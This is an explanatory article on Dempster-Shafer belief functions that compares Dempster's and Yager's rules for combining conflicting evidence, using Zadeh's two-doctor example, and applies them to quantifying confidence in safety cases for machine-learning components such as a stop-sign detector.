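# Dempster's and Yager's rules for combining conflicting evidence, and their use in safety cases for machine learning

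## Belief functions and safety cases

Belief functions are a mathematical way to record how far evidence supports each possible answer to a question and how far it leaves the question open. They come from the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, and the theory is usually called Dempster–Shafer theory. When two sources disagree, Dempster's rule discards the contradictory part of their evidence and scales up the rest, while Yager's rule counts that part as ignorance. Safety engineers have used these tools to put numbers on safety cases, the structured arguments developers make that a reactor, railway or driverless car is safe enough to use.

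The theory grew out of a 1971 Harvard course on statistical inference that Dempster taught and Shafer attended. Dempster had been working with upper and lower probabilities. In *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence*, Shafer (1976) treated the lower probabilities as degrees of belief and dropped the idea that they are lower bounds over a class of ordinary probabilities. On Shafer's reading, if a safety case gives a belief of 0.6 that a system is safe, the number measures how strongly the evidence supports that claim, and does not guarantee that the system is safe at least 60% of the time.

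### Masses, belief and plausibility

Belief functions start from a *frame of discernment*, written Θ, which is a set of possible answers to a question, exactly one of which is true. For example, if a doctor has ruled out everything except meningitis, a concussion and a brain tumour, and the patient has only one of them, those three diagnoses form the frame. Every non-empty subset of the frame represents a proposition. The subset {concussion, tumour} means that the patient has one of those two conditions.

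A *mass function* m gives each subset a weight between 0 and 1. The weights sum to 1, and the empty set gets 0 because one of the answers has to be true. Mass on a subset supports that subset and nothing narrower. Gordon and Shortliffe, in *The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, give the example of a smear that shows gram-negative organisms. This narrows the cause of the infection to a class of bacteria but does not identify which member of the class is responsible.

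Suppose the evidence about the patient puts mass 0.1 on {meningitis}, 0.2 on {tumour}, 0.4 on {concussion, tumour} and the last 0.3 on the whole frame. Two further quantities follow for any proposition A:

- *Belief*, Bel(A), is the total mass on the subsets that lie inside A, so that their truth implies A.
- *Plausibility*, Pl(A), is the total mass on the subsets that share at least one answer with A. It equals 1 − Bel(not A).

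| Proposition | Mass | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meningitis | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Concussion | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Tumour | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Meningitis or concussion | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Meningitis or tumour | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Concussion or tumour | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Any of the three | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |

The belief in "concussion or tumour" is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, since a tumour would also make that proposition true. Concussion has belief 0 because no evidence supports it specifically, but its plausibility is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 because little of the evidence excludes it. Beliefs don't add up the way probabilities do. Concussion and tumour have beliefs of 0 and 0.2, but their disjunction has a belief of 0.6.

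### Ignorance and even odds

Mass on the whole frame, m(Θ), supports no answer over any other, so *A belief combination rule for a large number of sources* (2018) treats it as a degree of ignorance. If all the mass is on the whole frame, every diagnosis has belief 0 and plausibility 1.

Someone using ordinary probabilities would probably assign one third to each diagnosis instead. But this adds information that nobody has. It makes "not meningitis" twice as probable as "meningitis". It also depends on how finely the doctor lists the diagnoses. If the doctor splits the tumours into benign and malignant, the probability of meningitis drops from a third to a quarter, although nobody has examined the patient. Gordon and Shortliffe make the same objection to assigning 0.25 to each of four causes of jaundice.

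Curley (2007), in *The application of Dempster-Shafer theory demonstrated with justification provided by legal evidence*, separates the balance of evidence from its weight. Compare a coin that has come up heads in 5,000 of 10,000 tosses with a bent coin that nobody has tossed yet. The balance is even for both, and the weights could hardly be further apart. A probability of 0.5 records only the balance. A mass function can put 0.5 on heads and 0.5 on tails for the first coin, and everything on the whole frame for the second. (A Bayesian can mark the difference too, by spreading probability over the possible biases of the coin, so belief functions have no monopoly here.)

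People who have to make a decision often convert masses into probabilities, which can erase this distinction. A common method, due to Philippe Smets, splits each mass equally among the answers in its subset, so both coins come out at 0.5. The alternative is to decide directly from belief or plausibility. *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) describes choosing the answer with the highest belief as pessimistic and choosing the one with the highest plausibility as often too optimistic. A safety engineer would presumably prefer to err towards pessimism.

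### Three numbers for a claim, and one for its source

Questions in a safety case usually have two answers: the claim holds, or the claim fails. Only three subsets can then carry mass, and the whole mass function shrinks to a triple (b, d, u):

- b, *belief*, is the mass on "the claim holds".
- d, *disbelief*, is the mass on "the claim fails".
- u, *uncertainty*, is the mass on "either".

Belief b, disbelief and uncertainty u sum to 1, and the plausibility of the claim is b + u. For the claim "this coin will land heads", the well-tested coin gives (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the untossed one gives (0, 0, 1). *The Dempster–Shafer calculus for statisticians* (Dempster, 2007) uses the same three numbers under other letters, as the probabilities for an assertion, against it and of "don't know". Subjective Logic, a related calculus, also uses belief, disbelief and uncertainty.

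Disbelief in a claim requires evidence against it. In *Probability judgement*, Shafer (2016) imagines that his friend Betty, who is reliable with probability 0.9, tells him a limb has fallen on his car. If Betty is reliable, the report is true. If she is unreliable, a limb may still have fallen. Her report therefore justifies a belief of 0.9, a disbelief of 0 and an uncertainty of 0.1, written (0.9, 0, 0.1). Similarly, when a system passes a test on a rig that engineers trust at 90%, the remaining 10% is doubt about the rig, not evidence that the system is dangerous.

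*Discounting* turns this idea into a formula. Let α, between 0 and 1, stand for the reliability of a source, as in *Independence of Sources in Social Networks* (2018). Multiply the belief and the disbelief by α and move what is left over to the uncertainty:

(b, d, u) becomes (αb, αd, 1 − α + αu).

Betty's report is the triple (1, 0, 0) with α = 0.9. Suppose instead that a test report would justify (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) if it were fully reliable, and the engineer sets α at 0.8. The result is (0.72, 0.04, 0.24). Setting α to 1 would leave the original triple unchanged, and setting it to 0 would give (0, 0, 1), which discards the source's evidence entirely. The arithmetic is simple, but finding α is hard, and the formula doesn't provide a way to do it.

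### Safety cases and their notation

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. (The wider term "assurance case" also covers matters such as security.) Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, traces the practice to a series of disasters, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. The practice has since spread to rail, cars, aviation, medicine and defence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) discusses safety cases for frontier AI, on the ground that these systems are safety-critical in some deployments.

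A system can have a safety case and still be unsafe. A British Nimrod aircraft was lost in Afghanistan in 2006. Its safety case had missed the key dangers, and Charles Haddon-Cave, who reported on the accident, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". Hawkins and the safety researcher Nancy Leveson both worry about confirmation bias, where engineers presume that the system is safe and look for evidence that agrees. If contrary evidence never gets into the case, d stays at zero in any calculation of confidence, and there is no conflict for a combination rule to handle.

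Engineers often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the early 1990s. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines its parts. A *goal* is a claim, and a *solution* is a reference to an item of evidence. A *strategy* explains how lower goals support a higher one, and a *context* defines a term or states the conditions under which a claim applies. Arrows run from each claim down to whatever supports it and may not form loops, so no claim can support itself.

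For machine learning there is a ready-made set of GSN templates in AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, divide the work into six stages: setting the scope, writing the requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Their running example is a camera-based detector of road signs for a self-driving car. One of its requirements is to detect any stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres. A cut-down version of their template for verification, filled in for this requirement, looks like this:

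| Element | Content | Supported by |
|---|---|---|
| Goal G1 | The detector meets the stop-sign requirement | Strategy S1 |
| Context C1, attached to G1 | UK roads, with stated ranges of rain, fog and glare | |
| Strategy S1 | Argue from tests on images that the developers did not use | Goals G2 and G3 |
| Goal G2 | The detector meets the requirement on the test images | Solution Sn1: test results |
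| Goal G3 | The test images are sufficient to check the requirement on these roads | Solution Sn2: justification of the data |

The diagram represents the claim that G2 and G3, if true, are enough to establish G1. The reader has to judge whether they are, and the standard warns that using GSN does not itself establish the truth of an argument.

### The confidence argument

Even when a safety argument is complete, someone can ask why its test results deserve trust. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues proposed answering such questions in a separate *confidence argument* in their 2011 paper *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*. The safety argument makes claims about the system and its hazards, and the confidence argument justifies relying on the safety argument. They list several ways a software test can mislead. For instance, the test cases may cover too little, or the testers may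 have run the wrong version of the software.

On a GSN diagram, a small black square called an *assurance claim point* marks each place where a confidence argument attaches. In the fragment above, there would be one on the step from G2 and G3 to G1, one on the link to the context, and one on each link between a goal and its evidence. At each point, the engineers have to give grounds for believing the assertion, identify the remaining gaps in their knowledge, and explain why those gaps are small enough to accept. On a strict reading, G3 belongs in the confidence argument because it is a claim about test images, not the detector. But AMLAS puts it in the same tree, so the two arguments are less clearly separated in practice than in the proposal.

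Hawkins and colleagues call the gaps *assurance deficits* and compare them to blind spots, because the evidence that would fill a gap might support the claim or count against it. This is close to what u measures. Evidence that actually counts against a claim belongs in d. The 2021 standard also lets engineers represent such evidence by drawing a *defeater*, a stated reason to doubt some part of the argument, and putting a cross through whatever it defeats. However, the cross can't show partial defeat, and the standard leaves it to expert judgement how far the effect spreads up the tree.

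Hawkins and colleagues kept to arguments in words and left the numbers to "those who believe that quantification can reap further utility", although a calculus of belief seems a natural way to fill this gap. One reason for caution, given in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), is that outsiders can hardly place high confidence in an AI developer's argument if its probabilities rest on subjective judgements that they cannot reproduce. Writing (b, d, u) instead of a single probability makes the doubt more visible, but somebody still has to choose the three numbers.

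### Why evidence about learned components conflicts

Engineers can check conventional software against a detailed specification, but a learned component doesn't have one. Paterson and colleagues point out that a data set largely takes the specification's place, so the evidence consists of samples. Samples from different places, or chosen for different purposes, can easily disagree.

The stop-sign detector shows several ways this can happen. Its images were taken in Germany with a different camera, but the car will drive in the UK, so a high score on those images is good evidence about German roads but not necessarily about British ones. The training data should cover all conditions evenly, while the verification data should over-represent hard cases, such as a half-hidden sign in fog and low light, so two sound tests of the same model may give different scores. In an illustrative plot, the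 detector meets its accuracy requirement only up to a simulated fog level of 0.5. The car's onboard computer also stores the model's weights at lower precision, which may make the deployed detector worse than the one that passed the tests.

When a team applied AMLAS to a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer, deployment exposed hazards that the design-stage analysis had missed. In one case, the system classified a cancer correctly but marked too little of the tissue on its map, an error that would have been scored as a success in a test that counted only correct classifications.

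Good test results and bad field reports can both be accurate. Sometimes they concern slightly different questions and conflict only because a broadly worded goal combines those questions. Narrowing G1 to fog below a certain level might remove the conflict. This seems worth trying before applying a formula, though it will not always work, since the car may have to drive in thick fog. Suppose the goal stays as it is. The discounted test report from earlier gives it (0.72, 0.04, 0.24), and a batch of field reports about missed signs gives it, say, (0.10, 0.70, 0.20). The engineer needs a single triple for G1, and the rule that merges these two determines whether the conflict between them becomes belief, disbelief or uncertainty.

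## Dempster's rule and the case of the two doctors

Dempster's rule merges two mass functions by keeping the combinations of evidence that can be true together, discarding those that cannot, and scaling up what remains until it sums to 1. For mass functions m₁ and m₂ on the same frame, the combined mass on a non-empty subset A is

m(A) = Σ m₁(B) m₂(C) / (1 − K), summing over all pairs with B ∩ C = A,

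where the conflict mass K is

K = Σ m₁(B) m₂(C), summing over all pairs with B ∩ C = ∅.

Here B is a subset that the first source supports, C is a subset that the second supports, and B ∩ C contains the answers that are in both. If B and C share no answers, B ∩ C is the empty set ∅ and the product counts towards K.

### The rule step by step

The stop-sign detector has a discounted test report, (0.72, 0.04, 0.24), and a batch of field reports, (0.10, 0.70, 0.20). The engineer multiplies each mass in one triple by each mass in the other and assigns each product to the intersection of the two subsets it came from. The product of "holds" and "either" therefore supports "holds", while the product of "holds" and "fails" counts as conflict because those subsets have nothing in common.

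| | Field: holds (0.10) | Field: fails (0.70) | Field: either (0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test: holds (0.72) | holds, 0.072 | conflict, 0.504 | holds, 0.144 |
| Test: fails (0.04) | conflict, 0.004 | fails, 0.028 | fails, 0.008 |
| Test: either (0.24) | holds, 0.024 | fails, 0.168 | either, 0.048 |

The conflict cells sum to K = 0.508. The other cells give 0.240 for "holds", 0.204 for "fails" and 0.048 for "either". Dividing each by 1 − K = 0.492 produces roughly (0.49, 0.41, 0.10). For any claim with two answers, the calculation is:

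- K = b₁d₂ + d₁b₂
- b = (b₁b₂ + b₁u₂ + u₁b₂) / (1 − K)
- d = (d₁d₂ + d₁u₂ + u₁d₂) / (1 − K)
- u = u₁u₂ / (1 − K)

The combined uncertainty of 0.10 is oddly low, given that the two sources had uncertainties of 0.24 and 0.20 and contradicted each other on more than half of the product mass. The engineer now has two nearly balanced beliefs and apparently very little ignorance.

The rule is commutative and associative, so engineers can add reports in any order, or one at a time as they arrive, and get the same result. *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* describes these properties as the rule's main attraction. Adding a completely uninformative source, (0, 0, 1), changes nothing. The rule is not *idempotent*, meaning that combining a mass function with itself generally changes it. If someone files the test report twice by mistake, the belief rises from 0.72 to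 about 0.92. If K = 1, the formula divides by zero and the rule gives no result.

### Where the rule comes from

Dempster's rule began in statistical inference. *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping* (Dempster, 1967) starts from ordinary probabilities on one set and a mapping that links each member of that set to a set of possible answers to another question. Betty's report about the fallen limb has this structure. The probabilities concern whether Betty is reliable, and each possibility is linked to a set of answers about the limb.

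Together, two such sources can point to an answer that neither gives alone. *Introduction to the theory of belief functions* (Pichon, 2025) gives an example in which an enemy will attack one of two cities or one of three military bases, and two spies send coded messages. The first message means "base 1 or city 2" with probability 0.9, and the second means "base 1 or city 1" with probability 0.8. Otherwise, each message means nothing. Both are informative with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and in that case the target must be base 1.

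Now suppose the second message would mean "base 2 or city 1" instead. The two messages cannot both be informative, because no target fits both. That removes the 0.72 and leaves three possibilities:

| What is left | Product | After dividing by 0.28 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first message is informative | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| Only the second is informative | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| Neither is informative | 0.02 | 0.07 |

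Normalisation here is ordinary conditional probability. Someone who learns that two events did not both happen rules out that combination and rescales the probabilities of the others. It seems sensible that trust in the first spy falls from 0.9 to 0.64 when another fairly reliable spy contradicts the message.

In his 1976 book, Shafer extended the rule to evidence with no statistical model. In *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40* (2016), he recalls using the rule to work out which of two rooms in his Kansas house was the original building. His evidence included the ceiling, the crawl space and what the neighbours told him.

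### The two doctors

Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy set theory, raised the best-known objection to the rule in a 1979 memorandum at Berkeley. As in the earlier example, a patient has meningitis, a concussion or a brain tumour. One doctor assigns a mass of 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a tumour, while the other assigns 0.99 to a concussion and 0.01 to a tumour. Neither assigns any mass to a set of two or more diagnoses.

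| | Second doctor: concussion (0.99) | Second doctor: tumour (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor: meningitis (0.99) | conflict, 0.9801 | conflict, 0.0099 |
| First doctor: tumour (0.01) | conflict, 0.0099 | tumour, 0.0001 |

The conflict is K = 0.9801 + 0.0099 + 0.0099 = 0.9999. The only remaining mass is the 0.0001 for a tumour, which Dempster's rule divides by 1 − K = 0.0001. The result is a belief of 1 in a tumour, even though both doctors thought one very unlikely.

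*General combination rules* objects that this result reflects the minority opinion. *An introduction to DSmT* (2009), which sets out a rival theory of combination, adds that the size of the two small numbers makes no difference. Each doctor could give the tumour 0.01, 0.0001 or 0.5, and the result would still be 1. This insensitivity to the doctors' opinions seems to be a flaw in a rule meant to summarise them.

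The zeros in the doctors' assignments cause this result, rather than the high conflict. Suppose both doctors give a tumour 0.99, and the first gives the remaining 0.01 to meningitis while the second gives it to a concussion. K is now only 0.0199, but the combined belief in a tumour is again exactly 1. In both cases, each doctor gives no mass to an illness that the other considers possible, and that zero eliminates whatever mass the other assigned to it.

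### What a zero means

Defenders of the rule reply that a doctor who gives an illness zero probability has excluded it. On that reading, the first doctor has shown that the patient doesn't have a concussion and the second has shown that it isn't meningitis. Only a tumour is left, even though both doctors thought it improbable. With the same numbers, the result seems reasonable for two friends choosing a film. Each refuses to see the other's favourite, so they will go to the only film that neither has vetoed.

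Bayesian updating on the same inputs agrees. Suppose the three illnesses start out equally likely, and each doctor's numbers are proportional to how probable that doctor's findings would be under each illness. Assuming the findings are independent given the illness, a Bayesian multiplies them:

- Meningitis: 0.99 × 0 = 0
- Concussion: 0 × 0.99 = 0
- Tumour: 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

After rescaling, the tumour has probability 1. Unequal starting probabilities give the same result, as long as the tumour's is above zero. So anyone who accepts the inputs but rejects the answer disagrees with Bayes' rule as well as Dempster's.

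According to the software guide *Zadeh Example*, Rolf Haenni argued in 2005 that the surprising result comes more from how Zadeh modelled the situation than from the rule. The guide instead gives each doctor a separate frame, {meningitis, tumour} for one and {concussion, tumour} for the other, and assumes only that at least one doctor is right. This puts 0.9801 on "meningitis or concussion", and the plausibility of a tumour falls to about 0.02.

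That looks much more like what a sensible colleague would conclude from the two reports. But under the weaker assumption that at least one source is right, agreement no longer strengthens belief in a claim. If two sources each give a claim a belief of 0.9, the combined belief is only 0.81, the chance that both of them support it.

*DSmT*, another paper from the rival camp, objects that Haenni solved a modified example rather than the original. It also rejects the argument from exclusion, saying that it merely restates how the rule treats a zero. The first objection is fair but limited. The second is weaker, because Bayesians treat a zero the same way for independent reasons.

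Zadeh also doubted whether such evidence can be combined at all. In *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, Zadeh (1986) recast mass functions as summaries of database tables and conjectured that two summaries may be combined only if a single table fits both. For a table of 100 patients, the first doctor's summary has 99 cases of meningitis and one tumour, and the second's has 99 concussions and one tumour. No single table fits both summaries, so under Zadeh's conjecture they may not be combined.

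Yen, in *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, replied that the two summaries need not describe the same patients. One covers patients who show the first doctor's evidence, and the other covers patients who show the second's. A consistent table then exists whenever at least one subset from one source overlaps one from the other, which is exactly when Dempster's rule gives an answer. Yen's tables also help explain why the rule concludes that the patient has a tumour. Nobody in the first group has a concussion and nobody in the second has meningitis, so a patient in both groups must have a tumour. This shows that the combination is coherent, but not that a real doctor's 0.99 describes a group in which nobody has the disease that doctor rules out.

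### Slightly fallible doctors

Real doctors make mistakes, and discounting lets the numbers reflect that. Let α be the reliability of each doctor, as before. At α = 0.99, the first doctor's masses become 0.9801 for meningitis, 0.0099 for a tumour and 0.01 for the whole frame, with matching changes for the second. Dempster's rule then gives these results:

| Reliability α | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour | Whole frame |
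|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9999 | 0.330 | 0.330 | 0.340 | under 0.001 |
| 0.999 | 0.471 | 0.471 | 0.057 | under 0.001 |
| 0.99 | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| 0.9 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.010 | 0.053 |

If each doctor's report has a 1% chance of being worthless, belief in a tumour drops from certainty to 0.015. The two doctors' original support for a tumour multiplied to only 0.0001, so even a tiny chance that one report is worthless outweighs it.

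*Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* rejects discounting as an ad hoc repair made by people who dislike the result. This is a good objection to choosing α after seeing the result, but it has less force if an engineer chooses α beforehand, since hardly any source deserves a reliability of exactly 1. The table shows a different problem. The belief in a tumour rises from about a third at α = 0.9999 to certainty at α = 1, and nobody can estimate a doctor's reliability to four decimal places.

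Pichon describes K as a measure of how far the modelling assumptions are invalid. At K = 0.9999, two reliable and independent doctors would contradict each other almost every time. Dempster's rule conditions on the rare case in which they don't, but it seems much more sensible here to conclude that at least one doctor is probably unreliable. Yager's rule instead assigns the whole 0.9999 to ignorance. *Infinite classes* accepts that users should check K, but notes that there is no theory for deciding beforehand how much conflict is too much.

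### Disagreements with probability

Another criticism is that the rule and ordinary probability sometimes give different numbers. Brodzik and Enders (2011), in *A case of combination of evidence in the Dempster-Shafer theory*, take three outcomes, a, b and c. One source assigns mass 1/4 to a and 3/4 to "b or c". The other assigns 1/2 to "a or b" and 1/2 to c. The only contradictory pair is a from the first source and c from the second, so K = 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8.

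| Outcome | Dempster's rule | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1/7 | 1/4 |
| b | 3/7 | 1/4 |
| c | 3/7 | 1/2 |

The right-hand column shows the results when the masses are taken as facts about one probability distribution. If a has probability 1/4 and c has 1/2, then b must have the remaining 1/4. In this family of cases the two methods agree only when K = 0. Brodzik and Enders also move some of the first source's mass to the whole frame. Dempster's rule then gives b a range of 2/7 to 3/7, while the probability calculation gives 0 to 1/4, so the ranges don't overlap.

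The calculation is right, but it applies to a different question from the one about the spies. Suppose a, b and c are fog, glare and dirt as causes of missed stop signs, and two logs cover the same set of failures. One log lists fog as the cause of a quarter of them, and the other lists dirt as the cause of half. Since both logs partially describe the same population, the engineer should subtract to find the share due to glare, not multiply the shares as if they were independent clues about a single failure. Brodzik and Enders conclude that a probabilistic reading of the rule's results is not appropriate in general, which matters to anyone who wants to report a combined belief as a failure rate.

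In *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*, Dezert, Tchamova and Han tried to settle the matter with an electronic circuit. It has three lamps, one for each illness, and uses 0.9 and 0.1 in place of the example's 0.99 and 0.01. The first half of the circuit sends about 32.5 milliamps through lamp A and 3.6 through lamp C. The second half sends the same currents through B and C. With both halves on, lamps A, B and C receive about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 of the total current, and they take this as physical evidence against Dempster's rule. But currents add, so the circuit was bound to reproduce the average of its two inputs. It also differs from the example in that two lamps can shine equally brightly at once, while the patient has only one illness.

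In a more worrying example from the same paper, one doctor puts 0.6 on meningitis and 0.4 on "meningitis or concussion". Another puts 0.8 on a tumour, 0.1 on "meningitis or concussion" and 0.1 on the whole frame. K is 0.8, but the combined masses are exactly the first doctor's, so the second doctor's evidence has no effect. The cause is again an exclusion, because the first doctor put no mass on any subset that contains a tumour. The equivalent in a safety case is a source with b = 1. Contrary evidence that is less than certain cannot lower the combined belief, and if the contrary evidence is also certain, the rule is undefined.

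### Deriving the rule from assumptions

Dempster originally argued for the rule by treating the sources as independent, then conditioning on the fact that they do not contradict each other. Wilson points out in *The Assumptions Behind Dempster's Rule* that if someone already knows certain combinations are impossible, the sources are not independent, so the first step has no justification.

Shafer later answered with a story about *random codes*. Several agents each pick a code at random and use it to encode a true statement. The receiver knows the probability of each code but not which one each agent picked, so the receiver tries them all. Some pairs of codes yield contradictory messages, and the receiver rules those pairs out. The agents pick independently and the contradictions appear only at decoding, so ruling out pairs is consistent with assuming independence. But Wilson doubts that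 people can often tell whether their evidence resembles a message in random code.

Wilson therefore derives the rule differently. A method of combination must give zero weight to contradictory combinations and to anything that a source considers impossible. Two further assumptions then single out Dempster's rule:

- **Assumption A.** Striking out one of the subsets that a source supports, and rescaling the rest, leads to the same result whether one does it before or after combining.
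- **Assumption B.** If a source supports two subsets, and every other source is certain and compatible with both, the combination leaves the masses on those two subsets unchanged.

The proof compares pairs of combinations that differ only in one source's contribution. Wilson uses assumption A to remove everything else, and assumption B then sets the ratio between the two combinations equal to the ratio of that source's two masses, which is also the ratio that multiplication gives. To link all the combinations in this way, Wilson first discounts every source, so that each has some mass on the whole frame and there is always a compatible intermediate combination. He then uses assumption A to remove the discounts.

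Wilson calls assumption A attractive but rather strong, and admits that it is unclear when it should hold. The two doctors' case needs neither assumption. Only one pair of diagnoses is free of contradiction, so giving the contradictory pairs zero weight is enough to produce the answer "tumour". Anyone who wants a different answer has to deny that both reports are fully reliable, or leave some weight on the contradictory pairs.

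Philippe Smets's version of the rule skips normalisation and leaves the 0.9999 on the empty set, as a sign that the true answer may lie outside the frame. In *The Unnormalized Dempster's Rule of Combination*, Pichon and Denœux (2010) justify this version separately, from the principle that one should not commit to more than the evidence supports. Wilson replies to Smets that an incomplete frame needs an extra answer, "none of these", from the start.

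### Independence and double counting

All of this presupposes that the sources are independent. When two sources support the same claim and nothing contradicts it, the rule reduces to a formula that Bishop George Hooper gave for witnesses in the seventeenth century:

b = 1 − (1 − b₁)(1 − b₂).

The claim lacks support only if both witnesses are unreliable. With b₁ = b₂ = 0.9, that happens with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the combined belief is 0.99. A third such witness would raise it to 0.999.

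Two test reports on the stop-sign detector, each with masses (0.9, 0, 0.1), might analyse the same images. If the only doubt is whether those images are labelled correctly, either both reports are sound or neither is. The second report then adds nothing, and the belief should stay at 0.9. Dempster's rule still returns 0.99, so the remaining doubt is a tenth of what it should be. The conflict mass K is zero, so checking it would not reveal the error.

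Partial overlap is probably more common. Suppose there is an 8% chance that the labels are bad, which would ruin both reports, and each report also has about a 2.2% chance of a separate fault. Each report on its own still justifies a belief of 0.9. The chance that both fail is just over 0.08, so the combined belief should be about 0.92. The engineer can get this answer from Dempster's rule by separating the shared doubt about the labels from the doubts specific to each report. The engineer first combines the reports on the assumption that the labels are good, which gives about 0.9995, and then multiplies the result by 0.92, the chance that the labels are good. Shafer proposed re-sorting dependent evidence into independent items in a 1984 paper that an AI conference rejected.

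This repair requires someone to notice the overlap and quantify it. In his 1976 book, Shafer requires "entirely distinct bodies of evidence", but many readers wanted a more precise test. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld objected that Bayesian theory at least has methods for deciding whether data are independent. Shafer answered that Bayesians also have to judge independence intuitively before they can apply those methods. He may be right, but an engineer still has to make the judgement without a precise test.

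Shared background knowledge can cause the same trouble. Dezert and colleagues note that Dempster's rule and Bayes' rule give different results when the prior probabilities are informative. Suppose two experts both know that 90% of similar components pass, and neither learns anything about this one. Each reports (0.9, 0.1, 0). Dempster's rule combines these into a belief of 0.81 / 0.82, or about 0.99, that the component will pass, although both experts relied only on the same base rate.

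*Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources* generalises Dempster's rule by replacing the product of the masses with any joint assignment that preserves each source's own masses. For two reports at 0.9, the chance that both are unreliable can then be anywhere from 0 to 0.1, and the combined belief anywhere from 0.9 to 1. If the reports are independent, the combined belief is 0.99. When the dependence is unknown, Destercke and Dubois, in *Idempotent merging of Belief Functions*, recommend an idempotent rule, under which combining the same information twice leaves it unchanged. For the two reports, this rule keeps the belief at 0.9. That is 0.09 too low if the reports are in fact independent, but in a safety case understating the belief is usually less harmful than overstating it.

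## Yager's rule on the same disagreement

Yager's rule multiplies and intersects the sources' masses exactly as Dempster's rule does, but adds the conflict mass K to the whole frame instead of rescaling the rest. Ronald Yager, of Iona College in New York State, proposed it in *On the Dempster-Shafer framework and new combination rules* (1987). Let q(A) be the total product mass that lands on a subset A:

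q(A) = Σ m₁(B) m₂(C), summing over all pairs with B ∩ C = A.

The combined masses are then

- m(A) = q(A) for every non-empty subset A except the whole frame
- m(Θ) = q(Θ) + K.

Every product counts towards either a subset or K, so these masses sum to 1. Dempster's rule instead divides each q(A) by 1 − K.

According to *Generalized evidence theory*, Yager accepted that the frame lists every possible answer but questioned the normalisation step. If two sources contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and we can't tell which from the contradiction alone. Yager's rule therefore moves the conflicting mass to the whole frame. Discounting also moves mass there when a source may be unreliable, and *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* describes K in Yager's rule as a kind of discount. The size of the disagreement determines this discount, so nobody has to estimate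 a reliability α.

### The two doctors again

The two doctors overlap only on a tumour, with a product of 0.0001. Yager's rule leaves that product where it is and puts the other 0.9999 on the whole frame:

| Diagnosis | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Meningitis | 0 | 0.9999 |
| Concussion | 0 | 0.9999 |
| Tumour | 0.0001 | 1 |

Yager's rule gives a combined belief in a tumour of 0.0001, compared with 1 under Dempster's rule. In *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, a survey for Sandia National Laboratories, Sentz and Ferson (2002) rerun the example with two experts who disagree about which component made a system fail. They point out that the combined belief is far below the 0.01 that each expert gave, which may also seem counterintuitive.

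A tumour still has the highest belief and the highest plausibility of the three diagnoses. The two rules always rank single answers in the same order. Dempster's rule multiplies every q(A) by the same number, while Yager's rule leaves each q(A) unchanged and adds the same K to every answer's plausibility. The two rules also give the same order if the mass on each subset is split equally among its answers.

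Dempster's and Yager's rules give the same order in an example from *A protocol for selecting a rule of combination* (El-Mahassni, 2019), although the paper reports a tie under Yager's rule. The example merges two sensors' reports about the type of a cyber attack. After conversion to probabilities, Dempster's rule favours one type over another by 0.43 to 0.42. The paper reports 0.39 for both types under Yager's rule, but its own combined masses give 0.412 and 0.407. Because the order doesn't change, the choice of rule matters when somebody compares the result with a fixed standard, such as the minimum belief for accepting a safety claim.

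Discounting the doctors has an odd effect under Yager's rule:

| Reliability α | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour | Whole frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| 0.99 | 0.0098 | 0.0098 | 0.0003 | 0.9801 |
| 0.9 | 0.0891 | 0.0891 | 0.0019 | 0.8199 |
| 0.5 | 0.2475 | 0.2475 | 0.0050 | 0.5000 |

The combined ignorance u shrinks as the doctors' reliability falls, at least down to a reliability of about 0.5. A doctor who may be unreliable contradicts the other less firmly, which leaves some support for the other's diagnosis. This behaviour can be defended, because a contradiction between two doctors assumed to be infallible shows that the assumption was wrong without showing what to believe instead. But it means that the combined u is not a simple measure of how little the sources know.

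Yager's rule has the advantage of avoiding the sudden jump in the belief in a tumour that Dempster's rule produces as α approaches 1. On a finite frame, Yager's masses are sums of products, so a small change in the inputs makes only a small change in the result. Sentz and Ferson classify the rule as discontinuous, which is true when the evidence consists of measured intervals, because a tiny shift in an endpoint can separate two intervals that overlapped.

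### No conflict and total conflict

When K = 0, Dempster's rule divides by 1 and Yager's rule adds 0, so the results are identical. Two reports of (0.9, 0, 0.1) give a belief of 0.99 under both. Switching to Yager's rule therefore makes no difference if a safety case records only favourable evidence.

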